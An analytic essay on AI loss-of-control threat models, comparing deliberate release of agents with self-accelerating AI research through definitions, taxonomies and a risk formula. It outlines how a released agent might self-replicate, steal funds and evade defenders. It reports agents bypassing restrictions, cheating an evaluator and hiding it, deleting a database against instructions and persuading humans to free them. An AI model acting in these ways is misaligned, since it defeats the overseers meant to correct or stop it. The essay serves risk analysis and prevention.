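# Two routes to losing control of AI: deliberate release and self-accelerating research

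## What loss of control means and the routes that lead to it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes three ways people could lose control of powerful AI systems. Militaries and companies could come to depend so heavily on automation that humans no longer meaningfully steer them. An individual could deliberately release a powerful system. Or automated AI research could advance faster than its developers' safeguards. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Writing in March 2025 for readers concerned with national security, they listed loss of control alongside two more familiar dangers, rival states and terrorists, and considered it the least understood of the three.

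In deliberate release, an individual knowingly sets a capable AI agent running without safeguards or a way to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "unleashing" an agent. In self-accelerating AI research, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do it faster. This is also called recursive self-improvement or, when no human takes part any more, "intelligence recursion". Gradual erosion of control is the slow growth of dependence on AI.

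### Some basic terms

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps with tools such as a browser, code or a payment account. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) distinguishes agents, which carry out tasks independently on a user's behalf, from chatbots, which respond to questions and instructions. For example, a chatbot asked about dinner suggests a recipe, while an agent with access to a grocery account orders the ingredients.

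Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run the model and alter it. Most users never hold the weights and instead reach a model over the internet, where the company can cut off their access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and the publisher cannot take back the downloaded copies.

Safeguards are all the measures meant to keep an AI system safe, including training, testing, monitoring, access limits and means of shutdown. For example, a developer can train a chatbot to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and a company can limit its AI purchasing agent's spending by giving it a payment card with a fifty-dollar limit. Both safeguards depend on who controls the system. Someone who has the model's weights can try to train away the refusals and can give the system any payment card they choose.

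A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Going to that spot had always earned the reward in training, and the agent had learned to seek the spot rather than the coin. Misalignment can also come from a badly chosen reward. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing their evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at giving correct answers. A call centre has the same problem when it pays staff per call and they hang up on difficult customers.

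### Two fast routes and a slow one

Suppose one person rents some servers and installs a very capable open-weight model on them. He removes its refusals, connects it to the internet and a cryptocurrency wallet, tells it to "survive and spread", and leaves it running. Hendrycks and colleagues take the idea from ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody instructed to cause harm but that accomplished nothing. They suggest that a far more capable agent could steal money through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, as North Korea already does. It could then pay for more computing power and place copies of itself in scattered datacenters. Researchers use the term "autonomous replication" for the ability to set up and maintain such copies without human help. Once the copies are running, the man who started the first one may be no more able to stop them than anyone else.

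The research route begins inside a laboratory. A company has an AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human, and it runs 10,000 copies around the clock. These are illustrative figures from Hendrycks and colleagues, but their argument holds with much smaller ones, since even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Say the company thoroughly tests its safeguards on the model it has in January. By March the copies have designed a successor that nobody has had time to study, and it is already working on the next one. At some point the safeguards stop working, though nobody at the company wanted that and perhaps nobody notices.

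People can also lose control of AI gradually, without a deliberate release or self-accelerating research. A firm might let AI systems write its emails, later run its projects and eventually manage its supply chains, because competitors that do so are faster. Each step saves time or money and looks sensible. After some years, nobody at the firm could do the work by hand, and turning the systems off would be about as practical as turning off the power grid. Armies face a similar pressure, since a force without AI would lose to a force with it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Kulveit and colleagues (2025) that traces this drift through the economy, culture and the state. Bengio and colleagues call such cases "passive" loss of control and treat them separately. A comparison of deliberate release with self-accelerating research can also leave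 them aside, because nobody gives up control at a particular moment and there is hardly anyone in particular who could have refused.

### What counts as loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which at least one general-purpose AI system operates outside anyone's control and people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. "Anyone" includes criminals, so a hacker whose agent steals passwords on command is a case of misuse, because he still controls the agent. It becomes loss of control only if he can't stop the agent and nobody else can stop it except at extreme cost.

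Other official definitions are looser. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a study from the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, point out that on a literal reading this has already happened. A coding agent wiped a company's database despite instructions to change nothing. OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product when asked only to find the cheapest option. Neither user could reliably direct the system, yet neither had much trouble regaining control. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also defines loss of control broadly, as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

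The strict definition has changed slightly. The first International AI Safety Report, from 2025, required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues found it unclear whether this included cases where recovery is possible but ruinously expensive. The 2026 wording includes those cases.

Chin and colleagues make a more basic criticism, that much of this literature describes loss of control without defining control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control because of AI systems far below superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They can also lose it without any AI system gaining control, since disruption is enough. This definition may well be closer to what people care about. But it also makes loss of control an old and common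 condition, as Chin and colleagues say themselves, so the strict definition works better for picking out the cases that nobody can reverse.

### The conditions that have to come together

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions: capability, propensity and an enabling environment.

Capability means that a system is able to undermine human control. Experts disagree on exactly which abilities this would take, but candidates include carrying out long plans, deceiving people, recognising when it is being tested, disabling monitoring, and replicating autonomously. A system would probably have to combine several of these over a long period, outside the laboratory, while people were trying to stop it.

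Propensity means that the system tends to use those abilities against human control. Misalignment is the more common worry, but Bengio and colleagues also consider that someone might design or instruct a system to do this. Even a perfectly obedient system could therefore meet this condition. The person responsible might be malicious, might believe that humans ought to have less control over AI, or might be attached to an AI system and want to free it from its restrictions. Nobody knows how many people have such motives, or whether they could direct future systems in this way.

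The environment, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, covers how critical the setting is where people deploy the system (a power grid or a bank, for example), what the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent with a cloud account may have somewhere to copy itself, but a customer-service chatbot that can only send replies does not.

In February 2026, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific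 Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and chaired the Safety Report, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". People stopped the agents, so the episode does not meet the strict definition of loss of control. The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen.

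Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject this account. They argue that the system did what its makers had built it to do, and that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when agents have a fixed goal, no legitimate means of reaching it and few enforced norms. In their view, talk of lost control moves the blame from the company to the model, when ordinary corporate liability already gives sufficient grounds for action. They have a point about the human decisions, and the panel also draws the immediate lesson that basic cybersecurity had been lacking. But their objection is mainly about who should answer for the episode. People provide an enabling environment by definition, so one can hold the company responsible and also worry about what a more capable agent would do in the same environment.

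### Degrees of severity

The loosest definitions of loss of control cover both an unwanted purchase and the end of humanity. To distinguish such cases, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They rated these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and defined three degrees of loss of control.

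| Degree | Harm | Can people contain it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience | Yes, fairly easily | An agent deletes a database against instructions |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Yes, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure; hospitals and ports slow down until people take the systems offline |
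| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible | No | Human extinction |

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control. They set its upper limit at about $1.4 billion of damage, based on a threshold that the US government used in 2011 to decide when a cyberattack is a national event. The scenarios in the literature involve far more damage, between $30 billion and $550 trillion. The boundaries are rough, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge.

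The scheme has a gap that bears on deliberate release. Because there is so little literature on persistence, Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both ratings, so no scenario on their chart can be very persistent and only mildly harmful. But an agent could conceivably copy itself from server to server for years, impossible to remove but causing only mild harm. That would be loss of control under Bengio and colleagues' definition, but it might count only as a deviation under the $1.4 billion threshold.

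### Who acts, where, and who could stop it

Deliberate release and self-accelerating research can both end with AI systems that nobody controls. They are worth comparing because they begin differently, and a precaution against one may do nothing to prevent the other.

One person could deliberately release an AI from almost any country, given the weights of a capable model and enough computing power to run it. Those best placed to prevent this are the people who control access to these resources, such as developers, who decide whether to guard or publish their weights, and governments that control the sale of advanced AI chips. Hendrycks and colleagues draw on nuclear nonproliferation in proposing to counter such rogue actors by tracking chips and securing the weights of dangerous models.

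Self-accelerating research takes a company or state project with leading AI systems and many chips. It happens inside the organisation's own datacenters, and its managers or its government could stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to step in as well. A state that felt threatened could spy on the project, quietly corrupt its training runs, attack the cooling or power supply of its datacenters and, in the extreme case, bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It requires a project large enough for other governments to find, and they may not find one person with a downloaded model.

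## How analysts tell the two routes apart

People who classify AI risks disagree about where to put deliberate release and self-accelerating research, although the two seem easy to tell apart because somebody wants the AI system loose only in a deliberate release. Deliberate release appears alongside bioterrorism in one scheme and alongside biased and unreliable software in another. Some analysts count self-accelerating research as a separate route, while others count it only as a reason why other dangers might arrive sooner.

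Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, consider a classification of AI risks useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. They imagine classifying risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which would cover every risk but teach nobody anything. The distinction between deliberate release and self-accelerating research must also reveal new risks or point to helpful interventions to be useful.

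### Sorting by what made the system dangerous

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, made what he believed was the first systematic classification of the ways an AI system becomes dangerous. His matrix has two rows for timing, before or after deployment, and four columns for the cause: people acting on purpose, people making mistakes, the environment (for instance, a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory), and the system "independently" modifying itself.

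Deliberate release belongs under "on purpose, post-deployment". Yampolskiy imagines an unsafe AI system that a laboratory keeps locked up for testing until hackers or machine-rights activists help it escape. The label is slightly odd, since the laboratory never meant to deploy the system. Self-improvement belongs under "independently", in both the pre-deployment and post-deployment rows, because a system that keeps rewriting itself has no obvious moment of deployment. Yampolskiy concedes that the line between the rows is "very blurry" for such systems, and suggests dividing them by whether the system has already passed human intelligence.

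He was thinking of a single "seed" AI that edits itself. In the version that worries people now, many copies of a model design its successor inside a company whose staff chose to let them. The "independently" column covers what changed the system but not who allowed the change, a serious omission for anyone who wants to prevent it.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks from MIT, took Yampolskiy's matrix as a starting point and split it into separate variables for the entity that causes the harm (a human or an AI system), intent, and timing. A deliberate release counts as human, intentional and post-deployment. Self-accelerating research is harder to code, for reasons that Yampolskiy's single column hides. The entity could be the AI systems that do the research or the managers who assigned it to them. Intent is unclear because a misaligned successor may cause harm on purpose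 even though every human involved wanted it to be safe. Timing is also unclear because a company might never deploy the model that gets out of hand and might use it only for its own research.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) also sort risks by cause in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They name four sources: malicious use (intentional), the AI race (environmental or structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal to the technology). They discuss "unleashing AI agents" under malicious use, right after bioterrorism. Loss of control comes under rogue AIs, where the causes are technical, such as goals that drift or a system that takes a flawed objective to extremes. Releasing an agent on purpose therefore falls under malicious use, although most of what the agent might do afterwards falls under rogue AIs. Self-accelerating research is not one of the four sources,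 but its ingredients appear under the AI race (competitors who rush), organisational risks (an organisation that neglects safety) and rogue AIs (a system that its makers can't control).

### Sorting by who is accountable

Critch and Russell object that Yampolskiy assumes a single intention shared by a system's creators. If several companies build systems that interact, no such intention may exist. They propose a decision tree, modelled on the fault trees with which safety engineers check that they have covered every way a machine can fail. It has five questions:

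1. Is one unified group primarily accountable for the technology? If not, the risk is diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, the harm is "bigger than expected", as with a laboratory leak.
3. Did they expect a substantial risk? If not, it is "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, it is willful indifference.
5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is criminal weaponization, and if so, state weaponization.

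Someone who tells an open-weight model to survive and spread falls under criminal weaponization if he wants to hurt people, but under "worse than expected" if he thinks he is liberating a mind and expects the world to be better for it. Strictly speaking, the tree doesn't cover him, because its questions concern a technology's creators and he only downloaded the model. But Critch and Russell discuss criminal weaponization broadly enough to include people who alter an existing system, such as someone who refits a delivery drone to carry explosives.

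Self-accelerating research can fall into at least three of Critch and Russell's categories. If a company sincerely believed its safeguards would hold, the case counts as "worse than expected". If it saw the danger and pressed on for profit, the case counts as "willful indifference". If several companies drove each other forward, responsibility may be too diffuse to assign. Dividing the route this way passes Critch and Russell's own test rather well, because the cases need different remedies. A company that misjudged its safeguards needs better ways to test them, while one that ignored a known danger needs outside auditors and a regulator, since it could ignore the results of better tests too.

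### Misuse, loss of control, or neither

Deliberate release fits more naturally into schemes that begin with loss of control. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by 96 experts, separates passive loss of control from active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. It then divides the active kind by whether someone designed or instructed the system to behave this way. Deliberate release is active and intentional. A single person could tell a capable system to resist interference and ignore later requests, presumably including his own. The experts found little work on safeguards against this, and most researchers had concentrated on unintended active loss of control.

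All this sits in a chapter on malfunctions, while cyberattacks and biological weapons come under malicious use. This is odd, because an AI system that escapes on someone's instructions is doing what it was told, not malfunctioning. The scheme has no branch for self-accelerating research. Instead, the experts list "AI development" among ten capabilities that might help a system undermine control, and note that it can enable others.

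In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published two years after the overview of catastrophic risks, Hendrycks and colleagues moved the unleashed agent from malicious use to loss of control and made automated research a separate route. They write that people can lose control "structurally", "intentionally" or "by accident", and they class runaway research as accidental. Their safeguards against loss of control address two problems, controlling individual AI systems and controlling populations of them during an intelligence recursion. Solving these problems would not stop someone who wants an agent out of control. The measures that might stop that person are still the controls on chips and weights that the paper proposes against terrorists.

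By contrast, the definition of loss of control in the EU's code of practice goes on to list possible sources, including self-improvement, self-replication and the autonomous creation of AI models, but not a person setting a model loose. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) quote this list in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, have no category for loss of control. They set out how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They distinguish four areas:

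- Misuse: the user is the adversary.
- Misalignment: the AI system is the adversary.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

Deliberate release counts as misuse, and unintended active loss of control counts as misalignment. Shah and colleagues group dangers that call for similar countermeasures, and they stress that the resulting areas overlap and do not cover every danger. For example, misuse means using a system to cause harm against the developer's intent, so the definition excludes developers who deliberately release their own system.

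Shah and colleagues include acceleration among their background assumptions. They find it plausible that automated research could feed on itself and leave very little calendar time to notice problems and react. They suggest that AI systems may then have to do more of the safety work too. They also assume that AI capabilities will not leap far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into them, even if advances follow one another quickly.

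Analysts disagree only mildly about deliberate release, because "misuse" describes how the episode begins and "loss of control" describes how it ends, so both labels can be right. They disagree more substantially about the role of speed in self-accelerating research. If the danger is a misaligned system, speed only brings it sooner, and the solution is alignment. But if successors arrive before anyone can test them, safeguards that worked at the old pace may fail, and speed is a cause in its own right. Keeping each advance small helps only if there is time to test it before the next.

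### The routes side by side

For practical purposes, the routes differ in the following ways.

| | Deliberate release | Self-accelerating research |
|---|---|---|
| Whose intention | One person or a small group wants the system to run without control | Managers or officials want faster progress, and nobody wants to lose control |
| Place | Any server with enough computing power | The datacenters of a leading company or state project |
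| Number of people able to trigger it | Everyone who has the weights and enough computing power, potentially thousands | The leaders of a few companies and states |
| Speed | Starting the agent takes minutes; its spread depends on its abilities | A build-up over months or years, then possibly very fast change |
| Warning signs | Few beforehand; afterwards, thefts and unexplained use of computing power | AI systems do more of the research, new models arrive faster, and testing falls behind |
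| Who can intervene | Beforehand, whoever guards the weights and chips; afterwards, cloud companies, network operators and police | Managers, their government and rival states |

The number of people who could deliberately release an AI can rise overnight if a company publishes model weights that only some of its staff could access before. No comparable event opens self-accelerating research to everyone, because that research also requires a large datacenter.

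Speed means something different for each route. A released agent may spread quickly, but it stays the same unless it can also improve itself, so defenders who study it for a month will know more about it. In a fast research programme, the company may have replaced the model they were studying by then.

The research route has better warning signs, but most of them are private. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, satellites can easily spot an undeclared datacenter. But they can't show how much of the research inside is done by AI systems.

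### Four cases that strain the distinction

If an employee of a company with an automated research programme posts the weights of its newest model online, the case resembles both routes. The programme produced a model that nobody has tested properly, and the employee has made it impossible to recall. But the leak does not spread the self-accelerating research unless a rival state with large datacenters gets the weights. Anyone else who downloads them gets a capable system without the means to run thousands of copies. The leak is also not quite a deliberate release until somebody runs the model without safeguards. Because it lets more people do that, the remedies are those for deliberate release. Shah and colleagues want to limit how many people can access the weights on their own authority. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend programmes against insider threats, and think companies can realistically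 defend themselves against ideological insiders, though not against the most capable states.

A careless open release is harder to classify. Suppose a company publishes a model in good faith, the model turns out to be misaligned, and agents built on it begin to evade their users' control. Shah and colleagues would call this misalignment, and the *International AI Safety Report* would class it as active but unintentional loss of control. However, many of a developer's defences against misalignment, such as monitoring and access control, depend on keeping the model on its own servers, so they are lost on publication just as they would be in a malicious release. Hendrycks and colleagues' 2023 overview gives the similar example of a research team that publishes a biological model out of enthusiasm, and warns that recklessness can be as dangerous as malice. In these cases, the remedy depends less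 on intent than on the fact that nobody can take the weights back, so any precautions have to come before publication.

The third case is a state that knowingly hands all its AI research to AI systems in order to overtake a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues call runaway research an accident, but they also consider loss of control highly likely if people start a full-speed recursion, and they fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of it rather than fall behind. For comparison, they cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who before the first atomic test put the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. If a government knowingly takes a far larger risk, the result is not an accident in the ordinary sense. Lawyers might call it recklessness, and in Critch and Russell's tree it would be willful indifference, since the government foresees harm without wanting it.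 The case still counts as self-accelerating research, because the place, the scale and the warning signs all match. But the government's knowledge affects the remedy, because a rival's threats can deter it from taking a risk it knows about but do little about one it hasn't noticed.

Finally, an AI system might persuade someone to free it. Shah and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights. They treat it as both misuse and misalignment and would mainly combine the countermeasures for each. But the helper might instead sincerely believe that the system deserves its freedom, or think he is making a routine backup. If the system has tricked him, he has not knowingly released anything, and the case looks more like an escape. Requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights would help in every version, unless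 the system persuades both. If the system is also the company's automated researcher, both routes contribute, because the research programme produced a system persuasive enough to get out and a person released it.

### Whether intent is the right dividing line

These cases lend some support to the objection that intent is a poor way to divide the subject. Intent is hard to observe, people often have several motives, and carelessness falls between wanting a result and not wanting it. Intent also makes little difference once an agent is loose. An engineer who has to remove copies from forty servers needs to know how they spread, but doesn't need to know the first man's motives. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions, one of them intent. It lists intent as "variable" for sudden loss of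 control, in which an AI system rapidly becomes superintelligent, for example through recursive self-improvement.

Barrett and colleagues offer an alternative that does not have to consider intent. Their method, taken from safety engineering, treats people and machines together as a control loop. A controller gives commands, actuators carry them out, and sensors report what happened. The controller needs an accurate picture of the process it is controlling. Analysts look for places where this loop could fail. A person who deliberately releases an agent removes the controller. In self-accelerating research, managers may still be giving commands, but their picture of the system is out of date. The method describes this difference well, but it is not ready to replace the older schemes. Barrett and colleagues worked it out for a simple control system and have not yet fully addressed AI systems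 that improve themselves, groups of AI agents, or systems without a single controller.

Prevention has to start before an AI system is loose, and at that stage intentions matter a great deal. Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment because bad human actors and bad AI actors call for very different countermeasures. Chin lists measures against intentional and unintentional harm separately. Those against intentional harm include identity checks on customers, stronger security for models, and efforts to detect and disrupt malicious users. Those against unintentional harm are better accountability and analysis of what caused past incidents. Identity checks achieve little in a research programme whose staff all mean well, and studying past mistakes won't stop somebody who does harm on purpose.

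The reply is convincing about prevention, except in the case of open weights. Anyone about to publish a dangerous model needs the precautions against deliberate release, whatever their own intentions, because they are also deciding for everyone who might download it.

The remedies for the two routes can work against each other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques and their foreseeable improvements plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that reliably does what its user wants is less likely to escape a well-meaning laboratory's control, but it is also more useful to someone who orders it to escape. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. To reduce the risk of misuse, they recommend more robust models, control methods and, especially,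 good governance. Without such measures, a company that worried only about its own automated research could build a model better suited to deliberate release.

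## The argument that one person's release could be enough

The argument for taking deliberate release seriously rests mostly on how many people could do it. Nearly everyone able to release a dangerous AI agent would choose not to, but if a million people could, a single exception might be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that one individual who unleashes a capable agent without safeguards is all it takes to lose control.

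Two years earlier, Bengio reached a similar conclusion from more general premises in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. Brains are biological machines, so it should be possible to build a machine that learns as well as a human. Such a machine would soon surpass humans, because it could copy itself and pool what the copies learned. If its goals did not include human wellbeing, it could do catastrophic harm. Bengio argued that even if almost everyone chose not to build one, one or a few "genocidal humans" would be enough once the recipe was public. So far, people with such wishes have been rare and have lacked the means. Even a nuclear bomb takes huge capital and expertise, and it destroys only one city or region.

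### Five conditions

For one person's release to end in loss of control, five things have to be true together:

1. Someone has access to a capable system. In practice this means having its weights and enough computing power to run them.
2. That person wants the system to run without control, and acts on the wish.
3. The system runs without safeguards, either because it never had any or because the person removed them.
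4. The system sustains itself. It keeps finding computing power, and the money to pay for it, after the person stops helping.
5. Defenders fail to stop it. Cloud companies, banks, police and other people's AI systems do not find and shut down every copy, or could do so only at extreme cost.

The whole chain can't be more likely than its least likely link, so a sceptic needs to break only one.

Anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can try to train away its refusals, so having access to the model is almost the same as having it without safeguards. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a precaution that is harder to undo. In the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues write that it can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences that developers add afterwards. But it addresses dangerous knowledge, such as virology, while a released agent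 mainly needs to write software, handle payments and work for long periods without help. Developers are unlikely to filter out those abilities, because their customers pay for them.

Closed weights can also be stolen or leaked. No theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but Bengio and colleagues doubt that AI datacenters could withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

AI models still lacked the ability to sustain themselves in early 2026. In laboratory tests of replication, they could not reliably complete some of the steps, such as passing the identity checks that cloud companies require.

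Even if all five conditions hold, losing control of the agent would not necessarily lead to catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues sketch one way it could, in which the agent takes over humanoid robots and uses them to spread biological weapons. Besides the five conditions, that scenario requires large numbers of capable robots and an agent that can design the weapons.

### Who would want to do it

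Malice is the most obvious motive. Torres (2018), in *Who Would Destroy the World?*, surveyed the kinds of people who might end humanity or civilisation if they could, including apocalyptic believers, extreme environmentalists and lone killers with a grudge against mankind. One such group, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoping to bring about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people, but the cult lacked the means to achieve its aim.

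In their 2023 overview of catastrophic risks, Hendrycks and colleagues say that sociopaths and psychopaths make up around 3 per cent of the population, and they expect some people who lose their livelihoods to AI to want revenge. The 3 per cent figure is a poor guide to how many would act, since almost no sociopaths or psychopaths ever attempt a massacre. Bengio adds hatred, anger at injustice and psychotic episodes, all of which already lead to smaller-scale violence.

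Other people might release an agent because they think AI ought to succeed humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Richard Sutton, a leading AI scientist, who considers succession to AI inevitable and thinks "we should not resist" it. They also report that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called it "speciesist" for humans to insist on keeping control. Holding this belief is very different from planning a release, and someone who expects AI to take over anyway has little reason to speed that up by running an agent on a stolen server. But the belief removes one inhibition against doing so, because a person who holds it may see nothing wrong with humans losing control.

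Sympathy for AI systems could have the same effect. People form bonds with chatbots, and some may come to see safeguards as imprisonment. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users. With some 700 million users, that is about a million people. Most of them presumably don't want to release ChatGPT, and they couldn't anyway, because they don't have its weights.

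Someone who sets up an agent to earn money has good reason to keep control of it, so that he can collect what it earns. He is more likely to lose control through carelessness, such as giving the agent its own wallet and forgetting about it, than to release it deliberately. Someone who releases an agent out of curiosity doesn't need any return from it. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes agents that people had set up to look for freelance work to cover the agents' own running costs.

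Dean Ball, whom Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) identifies as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says he has met people who plan to release swarms of self-sustaining agents. In *On the Loose*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he writes that some of them are well funded, that some see the release as performance art, and that others are fanatically convinced that mere computation can never be unsafe. This is hearsay, and people who boast about such plans may not carry them out. But it suggests that lists of motives should include disbelief in the danger, which may be far more common than a wish to end the world.

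### The arithmetic of many hands

A simple formula shows how rare motives and large numbers combine. Let N be the number of people able to release a capable agent, and p the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. Let s be the chance that a release takes hold, meaning that the agent sustains itself and defenders fail to stop it. Each person then has a chance of ps of causing a lasting release, and a chance of 1 − ps of not causing one. If everyone acts independently, the chance that nobody causes one is (1 − ps) multiplied by itself N times. The yearly risk of at least one lasting release is therefore:

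1 − (1 − ps)^N

Suppose a million people are able to release an agent, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. On average, there is one release a year. If every release takes hold, the risk of at least one doing so in a year is 63 per cent. It is below 100 per cent because some years have no releases and others have several. If only one release in a hundred takes hold, the risk is about 1 per cent a year and nearly 10 per cent over a decade.

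The next table keeps p at one in a million and varies the number of people.

| People able to act (N) | Yearly risk if every release takes hold | Yearly risk if one in 100 takes hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |

When the risk is small, it is roughly N times p times s. Halving any one of these factors halves the risk, so in principle a government could reduce it equally by keeping weights away from half the people or by helping defenders stop half of the agents that would otherwise survive.

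These inputs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. With a million people and one success in a hundred, a p of one in 100 million gives a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent, while a p of one in 10,000 gives 63 per cent. Surveys and crime statistics can't narrow that range much, because nobody has yet had an agent worth releasing. The little experience so far suggests that p is not tiny for weak agents. Somebody released ChaosGPT a month after GPT-4, the model behind it, came out. The risk so far seems to have been low more because s is low than because people have held back.

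### Why the releases are not independent

The formula multiplies chances as though each person's attempt were independent, but many of them would use the same few models and face the same defenders. For example, if one copy of a model can't pay for its own computing power, probably no other copy can either.

Whether the agents survive or fail independently can change the answer a great deal. Suppose again that there are a million people, but each has a one-in-10,000 chance of acting, so about a hundred agents get loose each year. If each agent separately has a one-in-a-hundred chance of surviving in the wild, the yearly risk is 63 per cent. Now suppose instead that there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that this generation of models can survive in the wild, and that if it can, every agent does. Each agent's chance of surviving is the same as before, but the yearly risk drops to about 1 per cent.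 The bad outcome would be much worse, however, because defenders would have to deal with about a hundred surviving agents at once.

A long run of failed releases is therefore only weakly reassuring. A hundred failures by one model are good evidence that it would fail again, but little evidence that its successor would fail.

People also influence each other. A widely reported release could inspire imitators, or somebody might publish software that makes releasing an AI easy, and either would raise p for everyone at once. An early scare could lower it for everyone at once if it led governments and cloud companies to tighten their rules.

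The people who can still act may also be more motivated than those who drop out. When a hosting site takes down a dangerous model, casual users often can't find another copy, as Bengio and colleagues note, but motivated ones can. If a takedown halves N by deterring the people least likely to act, it reduces the risk by much less than half.

### When well-meaning people decide alone

The same arithmetic applies to people who mean no harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the problem. Suppose several people can each take a step that affects everybody, and each honestly tries to judge whether it would do more good than harm. Their judgements will vary. If any one of them can act alone, whether the step is taken depends on the most optimistic person, who is often mistaken.

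For example, ten companies might each have built a model that would do more harm than good if published. All of them are careful and none is malicious, but each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 40 per cent. With fifty companies, it is 92 per cent. As before, shared information makes the mistakes less independent, so the true figures could be lower.

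Hendrycks and colleagues likewise write that the least risk-averse research group may decide for all the others. The unilateralist's curse also applies to someone who wants to free an AI system out of sympathy. He may be one of thousands who have considered it, and the others' restraint is evidence that he has overlooked something.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position defer to the group, for instance by talking to the others first or following the majority. This is good advice for research laboratories that know of each other. But a person who wants to cause harm has no reason to follow it, and strangers who have each downloaded the same weights cannot practically consult each other.

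### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

N depends mainly on whether a sufficiently capable model has open weights. Before publication, perhaps a thousand people inside a company could copy the weights. Afterwards, the number could reach a million or more. In the table, that increase raises the yearly risk from 0.1 to 63 per cent if every release takes hold, although in practice employees and strangers would have different values of p. The question is how soon open-weight models will acquire a dangerous ability after the best closed models do.

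*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts the delay at 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. More specific measurements fall within this range. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares models on the research group Epoch AI's index of general capability. It reports that the average gap since January 2026 was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

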